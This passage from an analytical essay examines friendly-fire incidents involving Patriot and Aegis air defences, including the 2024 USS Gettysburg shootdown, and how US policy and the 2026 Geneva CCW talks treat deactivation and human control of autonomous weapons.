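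Aegis and Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile, both date from the late 1960s, when the Pentagon considered merging the two projects. According to Montgomery, the Navy and the Army ended up with very different training and doctrine for very similar weapons. The Army relied more on the machine than the Navy did.

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its two crew members. The British board of inquiry found that Patriot had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had probably failed, and the battery did not yet have its link to the wider network, which might have given it better information. The Patriot crew had about a minute to make the final decision to fire. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably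 have led Patriot to reclassify it.

Psychologists call this *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. The term puts too much blame on the crew, because the Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system, and waiting would have risked their lives if the missile had been real.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The automatic mode mattered more in this case. According to Scharre's later account, the crew was responding to a false missile track when a commander ordered the launchers made ready. Because the battery was set to fire automatically, readying the launchers was enough to launch the missiles. The commander could have prevented this by keeping the launchers on standby, but did not realise that the order amounted to permission to fire.

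In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. The board recommended giving operators more control.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The most recent case involved Aegis, and again a captain decided to fire. On the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against drones and missiles fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group. It launched two SM-2 missiles within about a minute at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier. One hit its target after both crew members had ejected, and the other narrowly missed.

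Several sources of information had failed, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's investigation. The ship's IFF was not working, and the watch did not know it. A landing helicopter had forced the crew to reduce radar coverage until shortly before the engagements, and the radar plane overhead was also having problems. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's strike group.

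Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the data link between ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening. People on Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown".

At 11:25 p.m. GMT, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on a contact labelled a cruise missile, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain still gave no order to cease fire or break off an engagement for almost five minutes. The War Zone reports that calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard.

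The second missile apparently missed without anyone aborting it. The crew of the second jet told investigators that the missile's motor burned out and that it passed one or two plane lengths behind them before exploding in the water. The lack of any order also makes a deliberate abort unlikely.

The investigation held the captain responsible and called the decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. It also found that action at several levels could have prevented the engagement. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" among the causes, meaning that subordinates did not challenge the captain strongly enough.

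The Navy removed the captain from command in January 2025. It found that the IFF software problem affected other Aegis ships and has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the system. New software should make a repeat less likely, but software alone will not make a junior sailor contradict a captain during an attack.

### Has supervision become nominal?

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that air defences have made weak human control seem normal. They catalogued 28 systems and studied failures involving four of them. They say that as militaries handed more tasks to machines, operators moved from active control to passive supervision and ended up with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". The operator has little to do until something goes wrong, and then has to understand a complicated situation almost at once.

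At least 89 militaries operate air defences. Bode and Watts argue that decades of using these systems have created an unspoken norm about how small the human role may be, and that this norm undermines the attempt in Geneva to write meaningful human control into law. In their view, besides being able to abort, an operator must understand how the system selects targets, know what is happening around it, and be able to question its output.

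The Gettysburg case supports them on this point. The crew had a switch to disable the launchers and could call off an engagement. But the watch did not know about the IFF failure, the captain had lost track of the situation, and nobody effectively questioned the target in time.

The claim about a norm is harder to establish because an unspoken norm is difficult to verify. The US Navy's practice with Aegis also counts against a universal norm, since the Navy has deliberately kept a human decision that the system does not require. Studying failures shows how supervision breaks down, but not how often it works.

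Defenders of these systems answer that they protect crewed ships and bases from a narrow class of fast targets, while people stand by to switch them off. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with supervised defences against attacks that come too quickly for a human to respond, and the Pentagon has separate rules for such defences. Requiring approval for each shot at a supersonic missile could leave too little time to save the ship, and a crew that can see its gun misbehaving is much better placed to intervene than a soldier who has launched a Harpy.

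But the class of targets has grown. The current Phalanx can also engage helicopters, drones and small boats, according to the U.S. Navy. Many of these are slow enough for a person to identify, so the need for speed does not justify firing at them automatically. Hall (2017), a Pentagon analyst who favours greater use of autonomy, acknowledges in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* that the record of automatic defences shows a need for safeguards against civilian deaths and friendly fire.

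Automatic fire is easiest to justify when a ship is under missile attack and no friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby. It is much harder to justify near an airline route, or around a carrier whose own jets are coming in to land.

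## The 2026 Geneva text: how states use the precedents

The US Department of Defense's main rule for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), excludes mines, exempts supervised defences such as Phalanx from its toughest review, and would require a weapon like Harpy to undergo that review twice.

The department first issued the directive in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to a March 2026 report by the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise it, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell on 3 September, in the last week of the expert talks in Geneva. *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner that week, treated the revision as still pending, but a newer version may exist by now.

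### How the Pentagon sorts the cases

Harpy and Harop are Israeli, so their rows show how the 2023 version would apply if the Pentagon bought similar weapons.

| Weapon | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Gator mine | Outside the directive | None under the directive |
| Phalanx or Aegis in automatic mode, defending a crewed ship | Autonomous, supervised by an operator | Not required |
| Harop, if an operator picks every target | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
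| Fire-and-forget Harpy | Autonomous | Before development and again before fielding |

Three senior officials must approve at each stage. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from this review because it engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon system* (2023) gives "fire and forget" homing munitions as an example, and IAI uses the same phrase for Harpy. Nobody can recall either a HARM or a Harpy, but a HARM fired at a known radar would be semi-autonomous and Harpy would not, because no operator picks the radar Harpy attacks. The need for review therefore depends mainly on who chooses the target. Outside local defence, an autonomous weapon needs review even if an operator can stop it.

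The exemption for defences applies only if an operator supervises the system, the targets are equipment rather than people, and the attack is urgent or large enough to overwhelm the defenders. An attack by a slow helicopter does not clearly meet the last condition. The directive also exempts systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, to which the argument about saving a crew's lives does not apply.

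The directive requires ways to stop a weapon, but in vague terms. Testing and training must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that cannot do so must break off the engagement or get further input from the operator. Controls must include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive also repeats the Pentagon's principles for AI, which add the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

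A weapon without a radio link could satisfy the rule on breaking off an attack by shutting itself down after a set time. The AI principle comes closest to requiring an override, but it covers only AI capabilities, and a preset library of radar signals may not count as an AI capability.

The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a post on a West Point law blog, interprets the directive as requiring commanders to remain able to override a system when necessary. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) says the related belief that American policy requires a human in the loop is a myth. The directive's general standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and none of the provisions above requires a working link to every munition in flight. The ability to override that the Lieber post describes is therefore better understood as good practice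 than as a requirement of the directive.

### What "and/or" allowed

In Geneva, a Group of Governmental Experts under the CCW had been drafting elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Under III.7.D of the group's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025), states should ensure that LAWS "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation.

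Because of "and/or", a state could choose an off switch, a built-in mechanism or both. Spider had both. Harpy would comply because it self-destructs at the end of an unsuccessful mission, even though its user cannot stop it in the hours before. Under the clause, a timer could thus fully replace a human, even though it ends the danger only at a preset time and a human can end it when something unexpected happens.

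A state that chose the off-switch option would still not have to provide a complete override. The draft did not specify who or what would deactivate the weapon, or how soon counts as "timely". Deactivating a system is also different from aborting an engagement. For example, locking the Aegis launchers does not stop a missile in flight. The clause was only a recommendation, and the draft's opening lines stated that no part of the text had consensus until all of it did.

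Other clauses of the draft would prohibit the use of LAWS whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. The draft also calls on states to restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and to prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention. Sending a Harpy over a city for nine hours could breach these clauses even if the weapon satisfied clause D.

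### The American proposal and the mine rule behind it

The group held its final session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. By then the chair had reorganised the material into paragraphs 35 to 38, and the deactivation clause had become 38(D). The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of one afternoon early that week, covers much of the argument. The transcript is not an official record. Speech-recognition software produced it and often turned "LAWS" into "laws" or "loss", so the delegates' positions are more certain than their exact words.

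The US delegate objected to "in a timely manner" because IHL sets no abstract time limits on how long a weapon may operate. The delegate proposed that states should, "to the extent feasible", act to deactivate or neutralise a LAWS once the military purpose of activating it has ended, and cited as the model Article 6(3) of Amended Protocol II, the loose rule on scattered anti-vehicle mines.

A separate American proposal covered measures, again where feasible, to "redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement" or otherwise to monitor a LAWS and intervene. It responded to a concern, which the delegate attributed to Ireland and others, that a long time might pass between a human's judgment and the weapon's effects. The proposal filled a gap, because the December clause did not mention cancelling an engagement. The delegate said that IHL always requires a responsible chain of command, an assessment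 of the expected effects and steps to limit civilian harm for attacks. The delegate did not include the proposed measures among these requirements, and said that deactivation and intervention are at times not feasible.

The comparison with a mine has some merit, because a mine and a searching weapon can both outlast the reason for using them, and a built-in expiry works even when the enemy jams every radio. But time adds to the danger differently. A mine that triggers within a metre covers about three square metres, however long it stays live. A weapon that flies at Harpy's 185 km/h and watches a strip assumed to be one kilometre wide can search 185 square kilometres in an hour. If its planners confine it to a small patrol area, it soon covers the same ground again, but each pass may find a target that has arrived since the last one. Civilians can hardly avoid a patrol area that only the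 attacker knows, whereas they can sometimes learn where a minefield is and walk around it.

The test of military purpose also works less well for a weapon that searches for targets than for mines. A commander lays mines to block a road, and that purpose ends when the front moves on. Harpy's purpose, destroying air-defence radars, may last as long as the war, but its fuel lasts only hours. The American deactivation clause would require almost nothing new of such a weapon, since most of the likely mistakes would happen while it was still serving its purpose. The clause would matter more for a robot boat that could wait for weeks. But if a ceasefire suddenly ended the boat's purpose, a preset timer would keep running unless somebody sent the boat a command.

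The United States also borrowed selectively. Article 6(3) calls for a mechanism that disables the mine and a back-up in case it fails, whereas the American proposal mentions only "measures". Article 6(2) is stricter, holding scattered anti-personnel mines to the 30-day and 120-day limits with no exception for feasibility. It is arguably the closer model for autonomous weapons that target people. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes mines. Mines have their own protocol, so the exclusion doesn't contradict the proposal, but it does make a mine rule an awkward template.

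The strength of the proposal on cancelling engagements depends on when a state has to judge what is feasible, which the American wording did not settle. If the state judges on the battlefield, cancelling a fire-and-forget Harpy's attack is never feasible, and the state would have escaped the duty by buying the less controllable weapon. If it judges at the design stage, Harop and Mini Harpy are evidence that an abort is feasible for many missions.

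China's delegate did put the decision at the design stage, but proposed an even softer standard, under which states developing LAWS should incorporate appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities "as needed". The proposal didn't say how to determine need. The delegate reasoned that some small systems deactivate automatically when they lose their connection. That is a good reason to count automatic deactivation as compliance, but not to make the whole duty optional. In the same speech, the delegate wanted human control to be a core element of the text, yet had concerns about limits on scale, duration and area, and preferred to keep only the reference to types of targets.

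### Ireland's "throughout"

Ireland's proposal for paragraph 36 came closest to a general duty to keep an override. As other delegates described it, the proposal did not require control to be constant or direct, but humans would have to retain the capacity to give effect to their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Panama and Pakistan supported it, Colombia and Belgium said they could support it, and Denmark found it promising, but Israel had serious concerns.

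Pakistan's delegate explained the disagreement by distinguishing care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. If the law requires only care, a commander who planned diligently has complied, whatever the weapon could do afterwards. In March the United States had proposed the phrase "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute.

Singapore's delegate thought "throughout" seemed to imply constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. The example is convincing for a supersonic missile, which may leave a ship's operator about five seconds to intervene, but not for a munition that circles for hours. Even in air defence, whether a weapon passes Ireland's test depends on what "capacity" means. A Phalanx operator has a manual override for as long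 as the gun is on, so Phalanx passes if having the override is enough, but may fail if the operator must also have time to use it sensibly.

Finland's delegate correctly pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, so no operator could intervene at every moment. The drafters could address this by adding "until the point of no return". Finland preferred to delete "throughout the operation of the system", which would leave it unclear whether the duty covers the hours before that point. The delegate also said that onboard intelligence lets a LAWS abort an attack at any point of the authorised operation. That is an overstatement, because no computer can call back a shell in flight, and a weapon breaks off an attack only for reasons its designers anticipated. Harpy, for instance, breaks off only when its target radar stops transmitting.

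Norway's delegate replied to Singapore that, under Ireland's wording, if the law requires a human judgment at some point, somebody must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point. The delegate did not read the wording as requiring constant control. Norway's own version, which Pakistan was also happy to consider, expressly covered reassessment when circumstances change. The delegate argued that a decision made before activation is not always enough, because IHL requires constant care to spare civilians.

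Norway's reading largely answers the air-defence objection, since a crew can reassess very little in five seconds. It helps the user of a long-range loitering munition much less. A ceasefire or a column of refugees could make a new judgment necessary at any point in a nine-hour flight, so the user would need a working link for almost all of it.

Sri Lanka's delegate argued that responsible command and timely deactivation require real-time control, and that allowing "indirect" control would create a loophole for attacks programmed before the mission. On a strict reading, this standard would rule out Harpy but could still permit Phalanx with an operator watching, even if that operator understood little. Sri Lanka acknowledged the practical difficulties and welcomed attempts at a compromise.

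Israel's delegate argued that humans might exercise judgment through a system's design, its operating limits, the mission plan and the decision to activate it, without supervising it continuously. This fairly describes how Harpy works, though the delegate named no weapon. Israel also wanted the measures in paragraph 38 to apply only "where appropriate".

The same disagreement explains a long argument over word order. The chair had changed "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because the older phrase could suggest ongoing human control over a weapon in operation. Pakistan preferred the older phrase because "control" without "human" before it might include a machine controlling itself.

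### Control over effects

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) did not fully side with either camp. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that international humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon, but does require humans to control its effects by being able to anticipate, direct and limit them in the circumstances of a specific attack. In principle, a weapon that nobody can recall could meet this requirement if its user restricted it tightly enough beforehand.

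But the ICRC regarded the measures in paragraph 38, including deactivation, as a mandatory minimum and noted that they set no maximum area or duration. It wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. A tank is military by nature, while a school occupied by soldiers is military only through its use and may be civilian again by the time the weapon arrives. Harpy does well on this criterion but worse on anticipating effects, because its user does not know at launch which radar it will hit.

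The ICRC, Norway and Nigeria also asked the chair to restore a limit on the number of engagements. Norway's delegate described the limit as a practical way to make a system return to a human for new authorisation. It would add little constraint on a Harpy, which can strike only once, but would greatly constrain a gun or a reusable drone.

Ukraine's delegate defended paragraph 38 by pointing to parallels in the Hague Conventions and Declarations of 1907. The closest parallel to the deactivation clause is the rule that unanchored mines must become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. This precedent supports a stricter rule than the one under discussion. The states of 1907 agreed on a time limit and on when it began, while the December draft specified neither. A modern equivalent of the 1907 rule would give a loitering munition a fixed time to disarm itself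 after its data link failed.

### What states adopted in September and November

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to legal scholar Aurel Sari's EJIL:Talk! analysis, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The proposals made earlier that week were bargaining positions, and neither they nor the December clause is evidence of how the adopted report words the measure on deactivation.

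The definition of LAWS did change from the December draft, which described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology. The adopted paragraph 25 describes weapons and components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The chair said the new wording had the same meaning. Sari doubts this, because "operating together" could include a loose network in which different sensors feed a weapon at different times. If Sari is right, a duty to deactivate would become harder to apply, since it might be unclear which part of the network to switch off.

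Both versions define a LAWS by what the system can do rather than by how its user sets it. Read literally, they therefore cover any weapon that can complete an engagement alone, even if its operator can stop it. The adopted version also refers to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life", whereas the December draft expressly included weapons that a force could use without killing anyone. Phalanx mainly shoots at uncrewed missiles, so its status may depend on whether being able to kill a pilot as well is enough.

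The adopted text does not bind states. The group's task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and those elements could end up in a treaty, a political declaration or in no instrument at all. Sari calls the consensus a significant diplomatic breakthrough but expects the unresolved questions to return in any future negotiations.

States agreed at the CCW's Review Conference on 21 November to open a path towards an international agreement on LAWS. Most favoured a legally binding agreement, while the United States and Russia were reluctant, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).
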